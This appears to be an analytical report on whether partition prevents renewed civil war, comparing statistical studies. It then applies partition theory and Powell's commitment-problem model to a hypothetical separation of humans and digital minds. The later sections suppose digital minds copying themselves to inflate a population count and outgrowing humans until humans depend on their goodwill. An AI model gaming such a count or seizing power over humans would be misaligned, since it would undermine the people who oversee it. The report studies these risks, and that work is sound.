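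Armenians, for example, were 5.8 per cent of Azerbaijan's population before the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Afterwards they were 0.25 per cent of the population outside Nagorno-Karabakh, where almost no Azeris remained. The index is 100 × (5.8 − 0.25 − 0) ÷ 5.8, or about 96. Cyprus scores 35 for 1963 and 100 for 1974. A weakness of the formula is that it adds percentages of populations that differ greatly in size. Chechnya scores −367 because the Russians who stayed were a larger share of Chechnya's small population than Chechens had been of Russia's.

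Johnson scored 17 partitions and called six of them complete, with an index above 95: Nagorno-Karabakh, Cyprus in 1974, Eritrea, Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Bangladesh. None of the six returned to war within five years, while five of the other 11 did. If the five failures had been distributed at random among the 17 cases, there would have been about a 7 per cent chance that none was among those six. Comparing the six with civil wars in general gives even weaker evidence, because if each had run the one-in-four risk in Sambanis's table, there would still have been about an 18 per cent chance that all six stayed at peace. Johnson himself urges caution because there are so few cases.

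The five-year limit also makes complete partition look more successful than it was, because half of the six complete partitions were followed by another war within about thirty years. Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war in 1998. Georgia and Russia fought over South Ossetia in 2008. Azerbaijan recovered much of the land around Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and took the rest of the territory in 2023, when nearly all of the Armenians there fled.

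Johnson answers that wars between states attract more diplomatic pressure and end sooner. Ethiopia's civil war with the Eritreans lasted more than 15 years, while the later war between Ethiopia and Eritrea lasted about two. But the shorter war still killed tens of thousands of people.

In his 2010 dissertation, after fieldwork on the war in Abkhazia, he also concluded that separating the groups does not end a war already under way, although it may help to prevent the next one. Low-level violence returned to Abkhazia in 1998, after about 40,000 Georgians had gone back. Moldova stayed peaceful even though its partition left large minorities on both sides. He thinks this may be because its governments established control more quickly.

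### The 2009 replication

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reran Chapman and Roeder's main model and reproduced its figures exactly. They then changed one choice at a time.

| Version of the model | Wars | Partition coefficient | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, counting any renewed violence | 72 | 2.43 | 2.73 |
| Counting only a return to war | 72 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| Separatist wars only | 39 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
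| Original, with Croatia recoded | 72 | 1.37 | 2.05 |

A positive coefficient means that partition made peace more likely than a unitary state did. The z-score is the coefficient divided by its margin of uncertainty, and researchers usually call a result significant when the score exceeds 1.96. If a country had a 37 per cent chance of avoiding renewed violence under a unitary government, partition would raise that chance to about 98 per cent under the original model, or about 85 per cent with Croatia recoded.

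The estimate in the second row is too imprecise to support Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's view that it contradicts Chapman and Roeder's theory. They reason that a border that stops disputes from escalating ought to prevent wars above all. Only 16 of the 72 conflicts returned to war, so the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is wide. It runs from about −0.5 to 3.2, which includes both zero and the original 2.43.

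Their objection to the choice of wars is stronger. Chapman and Roeder say their theory applies to conflicts between groups with rival plans for a state, but their 72 wars include the Algerian war that began in 1992 and a communist rebellion in Burma. Removing such wars leaves 39, too few to give a clear result.

### How to count Croatia

Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991 and fought the Yugoslav army and local Serbs. Germany recognised it that December, a ceasefire with the Yugoslav army followed in January 1992, and Croatia joined the United Nations in May. Serbs still held the Krajina region and wanted to secede from Croatia. In August 1995 Croatian forces overran Krajina, and about 200,000 Serbs fled.

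Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl count two wars in Croatia. In their view, the first ended with Croatia's successful secession, and the Krajina war followed almost at once, so partition failed to keep the peace. They count no partition in 1995 because the Krajina Serbs lost. Chapman and Roeder treat the situation in 1992 as a de facto separation that failed, and date the partition to 1995, after which peace held. They therefore count Croatia as a successful partition, while Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl count it as a failed one.

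The change raises the number of failures from one in seven to two in seven. If each partition had faced the 63 per cent risk of failure found in unitary states, the chance of one failure or none would be about 1 per cent, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 7 per cent. One decision about one country therefore means that this simple comparison is no longer statistically significant by the usual threshold. In the full model, the same change cuts the coefficient by 44 per cent.

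Johnson also did not count a partition in 1992, because he was not convinced the war had ended. He pointed to the siege of Dubrovnik and battles between Croatian and Krajina forces in 1993. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl answer that the opponents and the aim had changed, since Serbs were now trying to leave a recognised Croatia. They add that most of the civilians killed at Dubrovnik died in the autumn of 1991.

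Johnson is right that people in Krajina would hardly have noticed a gap between two wars. But the 1995 coding is hard to defend as evidence that sovereignty brings peace, because Croatia had already been sovereign for three years and won peace by defeating a secession. The case fits Kaufmann's theory better, since most of the Serbs had gone.

The table shows that Croatia is not the only case that scholars code differently.

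| War | Sambanis | Chapman and Roeder | Johnson | Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1946–48 | Partition, peace held | Partition, peace held | Incomplete partition, peace held | Partition on the longer list only |
| Palestine, 1947–49 | Partition, peace failed | Partition, peace failed | Incomplete partition, peace held | Not included |
| Croatia, 1991–92 | Partition, peace failed | De facto separation, peace failed | War had not ended | Partition, peace failed |
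| Croatia, 1995 | Partition, peace held | Partition, peace held | Incomplete partition, peace held | No partition |

Palestine, Chapman and Roeder's only failure, is the most striking entry, because Johnson records five years there without even low-level violence.

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl then built their own list of 145 civil wars from 1945 to 1999. Their strict list of partitions has 12 cases, and a lenient one adds ten doubtful cases. They count a new war as a recurrence even when different groups fight it. They found that partition had no significant effect on whether war returned, using either list of partitions and either all civil wars or only ethnic ones. Higher income and faster growth after the war predicted peace much better. But of the four partitions this report covers, only Cyprus in 1974 is on the strict list.

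Chapman and Roeder had anticipated part of this criticism. They reran their model on all civil wars, once with Sambanis's original definitions, and partition still had a significant effect. They also argue that counting unrecognised territories such as Abkhazia as partitions makes it impossible to isolate the effect of sovereignty. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reply that the difference between recognised and unrecognised separation is not significant even in Chapman and Roeder's model, but the p-value of 0.07 is close enough to the threshold to leave the question open.

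### Why partitioned countries are hard to compare

Governments and armies don't choose partition at random, so the wars that end in it already differ from those that don't. Researchers call this problem selection. In Chapman and Roeder's data, a typical war that ended in partition killed about a million people, roughly ten times as many as one that ended in a unitary state. Peacekeepers were present after 71 per cent of the partitions and 33 per cent of the unitary settlements.

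Selection could bias a raw comparison in either direction. In both Sambanis's regressions and Chapman and Roeder's, peace fails more often after deadlier wars, so if partition is used mainly after the deadliest wars, it will look less effective than it is. But peacekeepers, a decisive rebel victory or a powerful ally may keep the peace after partition and make the new border look more effective than it is.

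Adjusting for the number of deaths creates another problem. Sambanis acknowledges that partition itself may have caused some of the killing that his data record as part of the war, and gives India and Cyprus as examples. A model that holds deaths constant leaves those deaths out of partition's effects. All four studies also measure outcomes only after the war ends, so they don't count the deaths of 1947 as a result of partition and can't test O'Leary's charge that the prospect of a border causes violence.

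Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl tried to reduce selection bias by matching each partitioned country with an undivided one that had a similar war, income and ethnic mix, then comparing their outcomes. With the strict list and all civil wars, partition lowered the chance of peace by 33 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.07. With the lenient list and only ethnic wars, it lowered the chance by 17 points. With Chapman and Roeder's data, it raised the chance by 29 points. None of the three results is significant at the usual level.

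Matching requires similar undivided countries, which often didn't exist. In Chapman and Roeder's data, the software found no acceptable pairs at its normal setting, so Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl had to accept looser matches. The method also can't correct for anything the researchers didn't measure. Two countries may have similar incomes and war deaths, but if one has the Turkish army on its territory and the other has no such protector, they differ in an important way besides the border.

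In 2000 Sambanis tested statistically whether hidden causes affected both partition and renewed war, and found no sign of them. Such a test needs a factor that makes partition more likely but affects later peace only through partition. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl now think the factors he used probably fail that condition, and doubt that anyone can find better ones.

A partition may also affect wars in other countries. Kosovo's rebels may have been more willing to fight because other governments had recognised Croatia and Bosnia. If so, some of the harm from those recognitions is recorded under Serbia, and a comparison that treats each country as a separate case would not link it to them.

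### South Sudan

None of these datasets goes beyond 2004, so they all omit the most important later case, South Sudan. Sudan's 2005 peace agreement provided for a referendum on independence for the south. Nearly 99 per cent of voters chose to leave, and South Sudan became independent on 9 July 2011.

War had already broken out that June in South Kordofan, a northern region where many people had fought on the southern side. In April 2012 Sudan and South Sudan fought over the Heglig oilfield, but the fighting did not become a full-scale war. In December 2013 South Sudan's leaders went to war with each other, and by one widely cited estimate that war had caused nearly 400,000 deaths by 2018.

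Whether independence kept the peace depends on the rules for counting:

- Chapman and Roeder classify a settlement by the arrangement in place when the war ended. Sudan would probably count as a case of autonomy from 2005, and the later independence would not enter the comparison.
- If the count starts in July 2011 and includes only fighting between the two former opponents, Heglig is renewed violence but not a new civil war.
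- Under Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's broader definition, the fighting in South Kordofan is a recurrence of war from the start.
- A two-year count that considered only wars inside South Sudan would miss the one that began in December 2013 by five months.

South Sudan also seceded largely along an old provincial boundary. Its later civil war supports Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's warning about new conflicts inside successor states, but we can't tell from this case whether fewer people would have died if Sudan had stayed undivided. The remaining Sudan has also had a devastating civil war since 2023.

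### What a null result can establish

A null result, meaning a failure to find a clear effect, can still rule out strong claims. In Sambanis's data, a new war began within two years in five of 21 cases of partition. If the true risk were only 5 per cent, that many failures would occur by chance about three times in a thousand, so the figures are very hard to reconcile with the idea that partition almost always works. They also count against the idea that only partition works, because 77 of the 104 wars without partition had not restarted after two years. South Africa and Guatemala made peace without dividing their territory.

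For ethnic wars, Sambanis's confidence interval for partition's effect on the chance of peace runs from a fall of 37 percentage points to a rise of 30, so partition could be very harmful, very helpful or neither. Seven of the 12 partitions on the strict list also resulted from the collapse of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, so the list provides less information than 12 independent cases would.

The most inclusive list of partitions has 22 cases, too few to reliably detect even a halving of the risk of a new war. If partition cut that risk from 26 to 13 per cent, researchers would need about 140 partitions and as many comparable undivided countries, by the standard formula, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

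## How far the comparison carries over to digital minds

Nobody has divided a territory between humans and digital minds, so any lesson about them from Ireland, India, Palestine or Cyprus is an inference. How reliable that inference is depends on what each mechanism of partition requires. Some mechanisms require only that two parties can hurt each other and that no higher authority can enforce their promises. Others depend on each person having one body in one place, taking years to grow up, and usually caring about a family and a particular piece of land.

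### Mixed populations without mixed villages

Posen argues that mixed settlement is dangerous when the same weapons serve for attack and defence and when people's safety depends on where they live. Software is at least as ambiguous as a rifle, since a program that finds weak points in a network can help someone close them or exploit them. Digital minds' safety could also depend on location, because whoever controls a data centre can cut its power. Minds running in a human city would then resemble the surrounded villages that Posen calls islands. But if they had copies elsewhere, they could survive the loss of the building, and their allies would have less reason to attack in order to save them.

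Humans would be exposed in a different way. If hospitals, banks and water companies in every city ran on AI services, people would depend on digital minds even where none ran nearby. Kaufmann's remedy of separate, defensible areas would not end this dependence. People would have to give up the services, replace them with software that has no interests of its own, or receive them by cable from the digital territory. The last option would put humans in a position like Pakistan's, which depends on rivers that flow in from India.

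Distance also protects less against software than against an army. The buffer zone in Cyprus works because soldiers have to cross it on foot or in vehicles, but a border between two connected networks has no ground to cross. One attack might also spread to every machine with the same flaw. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a massacre destroys a human country's production, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population can keep the hardware and take over its output. Attackers could therefore gain more from conquest than they do among humans.

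Kaufmann's premise that war hardens identities depends much more on human psychology. A digital mind could in principle return to a version of itself saved before the war, with no memory of the fighting. It could also preserve a grievance exactly for centuries, while a human family would gradually forget it. The four cases don't indicate which is more likely.

### The rush before the border

O'Leary's argument that the prospect of partition causes violence carries over almost unchanged. It applies wherever what each side holds beforehand affects what it gets. Britain sorted the districts of the Punjab and Bengal by a census that rival communities had tried to influence. Those communities could exaggerate their numbers, but they couldn't quickly add adults. If officials allotted territory to digital minds by counting them on a certain date, any group of digital minds would gain by copying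 itself before then, and its human opponents would gain by switching its members off.

A referendum would have the same weakness. A commission could ignore population size and divide land, chips and electricity by a fixed formula. Digital minds could then not gain a larger share by copying themselves, but if the formula favoured whoever already held the power stations, both sides would rush to seize them.

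Even an honest count of digital minds would be difficult. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), the philosopher Derek Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, mostly counts the separate characters that users interact with, because one model on one group of chips might act as a hundred different friends. The Irish Boundary Commission had to decide which districts to count, but everyone agreed on what one inhabitant was.

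The Punjab's death toll is a poorer guide, because the collapse of impartial policing contributed so much to it. A division between humans and digital minds need not happen while a government is leaving, so working states could keep order during it. This is an advantage over 1947, unless governments turn to separation because they are already losing control.

### Moving a mind that can leave a copy behind

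Moving a digital mind could take minutes, and nobody would die on the road, as many people did between Lahore and Amritsar during the partition of India. Shiller suggests that a program as complex as Llama-3 405B, a language model with 405 billion adjustable numbers, might be enough for a mind if it were built the right way. A program that size, stored at two bytes per number, would take up 810 gigabytes, which a fast commercial link carrying 10 gigabits a second could send in about 11 minutes.

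The new territory would still need hardware to run on. A million of the leading AI chips of 2025 draw about a gigawatt before cooling, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Chips, power stations and cooling systems can't be moved any faster than other heavy freight. A digital refugee who arrived before the hardware was ready would have to wait in storage, which might be harmless or amount to indefinite detention.

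The larger difference is that sending a file doesn't remove the original, so moving a digital mind means copying it and then deleting or permanently stopping the version left behind. Bostrom and Shulman think a move between computers can satisfy a mind's interest in survival, and needn't be wrong if the mind consents. But Sekatskaya's proposed contract would make deleting a digital agent a crime. If officials left the originals running, the transfer would create a second population without reducing the first, and the census method that economists used for India would show nobody missing.

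Digital minds' consent to being moved would be hard to judge because their makers could have designed them to agree, a problem that did not arise in Cyprus in 1975. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent can't reliably protect a digital mind if its makers have engineered the consent. The rule that only the consent of the people being moved can make a transfer lawful would therefore protect digital minds less than it protects humans.

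A digital mind's files would be easier to move than its relationships. If a family's companion or a patient's therapist is a digital mind, removing it harms the people who stay. Governments could pay for lost hardware, as Greece and Turkey tried to pay for lost houses, but they could not replace a friend of ten years with another of the same kind and value.

### Who would be left on the other side

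Almost any rule for assigning minds to territories would leave residual minorities. Brain emulations are the hardest case. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that waking up as one would count as survival, much as waking from a coma does. An emulated woman might remember a childhood in Cork, be married to someone with a biological body and own a house. A rule based on hardware would send her to the digital side, while a rule based on memory and family would let her stay. The Lausanne exchange had a similar problem because it sorted people by religion and ignored their language.

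There may be few emulations at first. The 67 experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of subjective experience, but they expected machine learning systems to come first. Shiller expects AI replicas of dead people to remain a niche product.

Some humans would choose to live among digital minds, for work, love or curiosity. They would need food, air and doctors in a place that otherwise had no need for such things, and would depend on its authorities much as the few Greek Cypriots in the Karpas do. The Muslim League hoped that minorities on each side would protect one another, because harming one would invite retaliation against the other. This would be even less reliable here. If a digital mind has a backup, its side may lose little when it is killed, because it can be restored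 and a human can't. The threat of retaliation would then restrain the digital minds less than the humans.

The largest minority might be AIs attached to human households. In Shiller's median forecast, most digital minds are assistants, companions and characters in games. But Caviola and Saad's experts gave a median estimate that only 10 per cent would be designed specifically for social interaction with humans, although about a third of the experts expected a majority. Separation would be much easier if the typical digital mind worked in a research laboratory than if it cared for an elderly person at home.

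Household AIs would probably face the suspicion of disloyalty that Arab citizens of Israel faced under military rule. That suspicion would be more justified than it was in Israel if someone in the digital territory could alter the AIs' software remotely. A human government could take control of the software updates, but it would then control the minds of a minority, a power that no government in the four cases had.

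Power sharing on Northern Ireland's model would soon break down, because a digital minority could increase its share of the seats by copying itself. Copying would not change fixed quotas, such as those in the Cypriot constitution of 1960. However, Greek Cypriots resented those quotas as too generous to the Turkish Cypriot minority, and a digital population's fixed quota could become far more out of proportion to its numbers, in either direction.

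### Ancestry and homeland

Digital minds might have something like ancestry. Copies of one model would be more closely related than human siblings, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies may share rights and responsibilities, for instance over a common reputation or invention. But digital minds need not be related to each other. A company in California and a company in China could each create a population, and the two might have nothing in common except their hardware. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected early production to be concentrated in the United States and China.

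A state for all digital minds might therefore resemble Pakistan in 1947, which joined two populations because both were mostly Muslim, though language and power turned out to matter more to them. But copies with identical goals could also be more united than any nation has been. A border would protect humans from a united digital state only if that state respected it, and from a divided one only if its civil wars did not spill over.

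Digital minds seem much less likely to have a homeland. A system trained in several data centres and running in dozens has no obvious birthplace, and it might value a site only for its cheap electricity. If so, money or better hardware elsewhere could fully make up for losing a site, which would remove one source of lasting trouble on the digital side. This is a guess about motives, though. AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of attachment to places, and brain emulations would keep their human attachments.

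Humans would still have homelands, so creating a digital state in Nevada or the Sahara would be a partition by O'Leary's definition, while creating one on an asteroid would not. The security dilemma and the commitment problem don't depend on homelands, so they would arise in either place.

### How fast a digital population could grow

The human populations in the four cases grew slowly, but Shiller forecasts that a digital population might grow much faster. He looks for signs of stable goals, personality, learning, intelligence and an ability to act in an environment, but doesn't require consciousness.

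| Year | Median forecast | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.82 million | 265 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.51 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.19 billion |
| 2050 | 1.34 billion | 12.1 billion |

The means are higher because a few unlikely scenarios have enormous numbers of digital minds. At the median, their number grows about 52-fold between 2030 and 2035, doubling roughly every ten and a half months. By 2050 there would be about one digital mind for every seven people at the median, while at the mean they would outnumber humans.

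Shiller's second method estimates the number of digital minds from the supply of chips, and its results vary widely with how much computation each mind is assumed to need. In a moderate scenario for 2035, digital minds use 0.01 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. That share could run 532 million minds the size of a small language model, but only about 745,000 if each needed as much computation as the human brain is commonly estimated to use.

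A large population of digital minds may not be a powerful one. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for about six hours a week, and a billion such friends might have no common purpose. But his forecasts assume that people create digital minds to meet human demand, and he notes that they leave out AIs that reproduce on their own. Shulman and Bostrom argue that copying could bring about population changes in a fraction of one lifetime that would take humans centuries, as long as the new minds earned enough to pay for their hardware.

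The median answer in Caviola and Saad's survey was that digital minds' combined capacity for well-being could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one. This estimate is conditional on the first digital mind being a machine-learning system created by 2040, and the sample probably overrepresented people who think the subject important. No border commission has had to draw a border for a population that might become fifty times larger within five years.

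Speed of thought would also change what counts as a long peace. A digital mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human would experience half a century, about the time since the invasion of Cyprus, in less than three weeks of calendar time. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and revolutions came as often in digital time as they have historically in human time, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime.

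### A border with no outside guarantor

Outsiders maintained most of the dividing lines that lasted, as Turkey and the United Nations do in Cyprus and Britain did in Northern Ireland. A border between humans and all digital minds would have no such outsider, because every government on Earth would be on the human side. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* likewise assumes that no higher authority exists to enforce contracts between humans and a superintelligence.

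The four cases suggest two reasons not to give this too much weight. First, outside powers were often partisan or absent. Turkey invaded Cyprus, whose constitution it had guaranteed, and Britain refused to enforce the United Nations plan for Palestine. Second, some borders have lasted without a guarantor, such as the line in Kashmir, although it has not brought peace.

Bostrom and Shulman propose an artificial substitute they call a treaty bot, an AI built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two parties that distrust each other might build one together, so that both understand how it works. This fails if one party can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Alternatively, the less capable party could design it and the more capable party could inspect and accept it. This fails if the less capable party can't build one strong enough to enforce the agreement. Humans would probably be the less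 capable party before long, so this second method would work only for a limited time.

### A bargain that cannot hold

Rapid growth and the lack of a guarantor are dangerous together, as a small example shows. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) by the political scientist Robert Powell.

In a simple two-period model, humans and digital minds divide a prize worth 1 in each period. If they fight in the first period, the winner keeps both prizes. Humans would win a war in the first period with probability 0.8, but in the second with probability only 0.2, because the digital side is growing. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting in the first period is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to humans.

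Digital minds would like to prevent the attack by making concessions, but the most they can offer humans in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, digital minds could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so they would accept no less, which leaves humans at most 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to humans, less than the 1.5 they expect from war, so they attack. Both sides would have preferred a division that gave humans 1.6 and digital minds 0.4, but digital minds can't bind themselves to honour it once they are strong.

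Powell's general rule is that war follows when power shifts by more than the surplus that peace would save. Here, the amount digital minds can get by fighting rises by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7. The surplus is the total prize minus what the two sides could get by fighting now, or 2 − (1.5 + 0.3) = 0.2. This shift is larger than the surplus, so no bargain holds, even though neither side hates the other or misjudges the other's strength.

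Now suppose that separation raises each side's loss from war to 0.4. War is then worth 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 to humans. In the second period, digital minds could get only 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 by fighting, so humans could keep up to 0.6. The best peace is therefore worth 1.6 to humans. The table adds three other cases.

| What separation does | War now, for humans | Best peace, for humans | Can a bargain hold? |
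|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: humans' chance falls from 0.8 to 0.2, war costs each side 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | No |
| Raises each side's cost to 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Raises only humans' cost, to 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | No |
| Slows growth, so that humans' chance falls only to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Raises each side's cost to 0.25 but speeds growth, so that humans' later chance is 0 | 1.35 | 1.25 | No |

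With the original odds, a bargain becomes possible once the two sides' combined losses from war reach 0.4, but it is still not certain. If those losses were 0.4 each, humans would have no credible threat in the second period, so digital minds could demand that period's whole prize. Humans who foresaw this would expect only 1 from peace and 1.2 from war, so they would fight. Peace would be safe from such a demand only if each side's losses from war were at least 0.6.

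A border therefore helps only if it increases the losses an attacker would suffer or slows the shift in power. The border in the last row of the table increases those losses but still fails, because it also lets the stronger side grow faster.

### What a border would do to the costs and the growth

Separation could make war harder to wage if each side ran its own power, water and computing, and if an attacker had to cross a great distance to reach anything valuable. It could also weaken a deterrent, because a superintelligence that no longer traded with humans would lose less by destroying them. Trade across the border would preserve this deterrent, but it would require a connection that either side could use to attack.

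Peace is even harder if a surprise attack gives the attacker a large advantage. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of the prize. In Powell's analysis of first strikes, no division of the prize satisfies both sides if a side's chance of winning is more than d ÷ (1 − d) higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the advantage must exceed 25 percentage points before peace fails. If a cyberattack destroys only a twentieth, an advantage of about 5 points is enough.

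Space may be the worst location for a digital territory, although it is the most popular, because of how fast a society could grow there. Powell shows that giving up territory can lead to war when the territory is a source of power and so strengthens the next demand. Bostrom and Shulman think a society with access to unclaimed resources in space could quickly dwarf a society without access and leave it powerless in a conflict. A treaty that gave humans the Earth and digital minds everything else would speed up the shift in power that makes humans want to attack first, even though it would look generous to both sides. Once humans were too weak to attack, they could no longer start such a war, but they would depend on the digital minds' goodwill.

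An agreement to limit growth would deal with the problem more directly. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, uses a mathematical model to show that shifts in power never cause war if countries can negotiate over the things that make them powerful. States do this when they agree to demilitarised zones or to abandon weapons programmes. Humans and digital minds might agree to limits on chips, electricity or rocket launches, which inspectors could check more easily than the number of copies running inside a computer. Powell notes in a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that outside help can also ease a commitment problem. Humans and digital minds, however, would have no outside party to ask.

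Somebody would have to check that the digital side kept to its ceilings. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that examines a private computer completely, reports only whether anything illegal is going on, and then discards its memories. Regular inspections of this kind would leave the digital territory far from sovereign. Chapman and Roeder value sovereignty because it removes the need for joint decisions, and inspections would bring those decisions back. Chapman and Roeder's argument for a clean break therefore supports different borders from Powell's argument for controlling growth. Powell's seems more urgent because a digital population can double in a year.

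### Reasons separation might work better than it did among humans

Supporters of separation can point to three advantages that Radcliffe did not have.

Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs in Punjab needed the same canals, but humans and digital minds might flourish in different places. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, compares the boundary between them to a treeline, above which grass survives because trees can't grow there. Solar panels to power AIs would work best in deserts, and Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground, so AIs that could live in space would have good reason to move there.

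Bardi accepts that humans and AIs compete for land now, and the move to space has barely started. Beals (2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*) announced Google's first test of its AI chips in space on 1 October. The satellite carries four chips (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*), and Google will run experiments on it for a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*). By Shiller's rough estimate, factories on Earth were producing the equivalent of five million leading AI chips a year in 2025. Even in Bardi's scenario, AIs might keep parts of the equatorial regions and mine the Earth's remaining minerals, and humans might fall back to simpler technology. Bardi's argument is plausible for a distant future, but the dangerous period comes earlier, while both populations still need the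 same planet.

Digital minds don't eat, so they would not want fields for the reason that refugees in the Punjab did, but the data centres they run on can still displace farmers. According to *The US Data Center Boom Is Feeding on the Nation's Agricultural Crisis* (Graddy-Lovelace, 2026), more than a third of the data centres planned or under construction in the United States are taking farmland, tens of thousands of acres in total. That is a tiny share of the country's nearly 900 million acres of farmland. Other data centres are replacing shrubland and forest, according to CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*.

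The conflict over water and electricity is sharper than the conflict over land. Lozano Carver (2026), in *Data center boom threatens Texas agriculture industry*, reports that data centres and farms in Texas depend on the same supplies of both. A border could give each side its own land quite easily, but two territories sharing an aquifer or power grid would have the problem that Radcliffe had with the canals. The ease of dividing the land is therefore a real advantage only if the digital side builds separate supplies.

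Digital minds with a claim to territory may not exist yet, so governments could settle the rules before anyone would have to move. They could decide where large data centres go, keep essential human services independent of them, and agree on limits on copying digital minds. None of the four partitions offered this chance. But time alone did little to help the planners in Palestine, who never found a border that both communities would accept.

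There may also be less time than it seems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years, while human thought and institutions would not speed up to match. They compare this to people living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, Radcliffe's five weeks would shrink to about three and a half days. Future AI advisers could help with some decisions, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the acceleration begins. The bargaining example also supports acting early, because the side that is about to become stronger has the most reason to accept limits while it is still weak.
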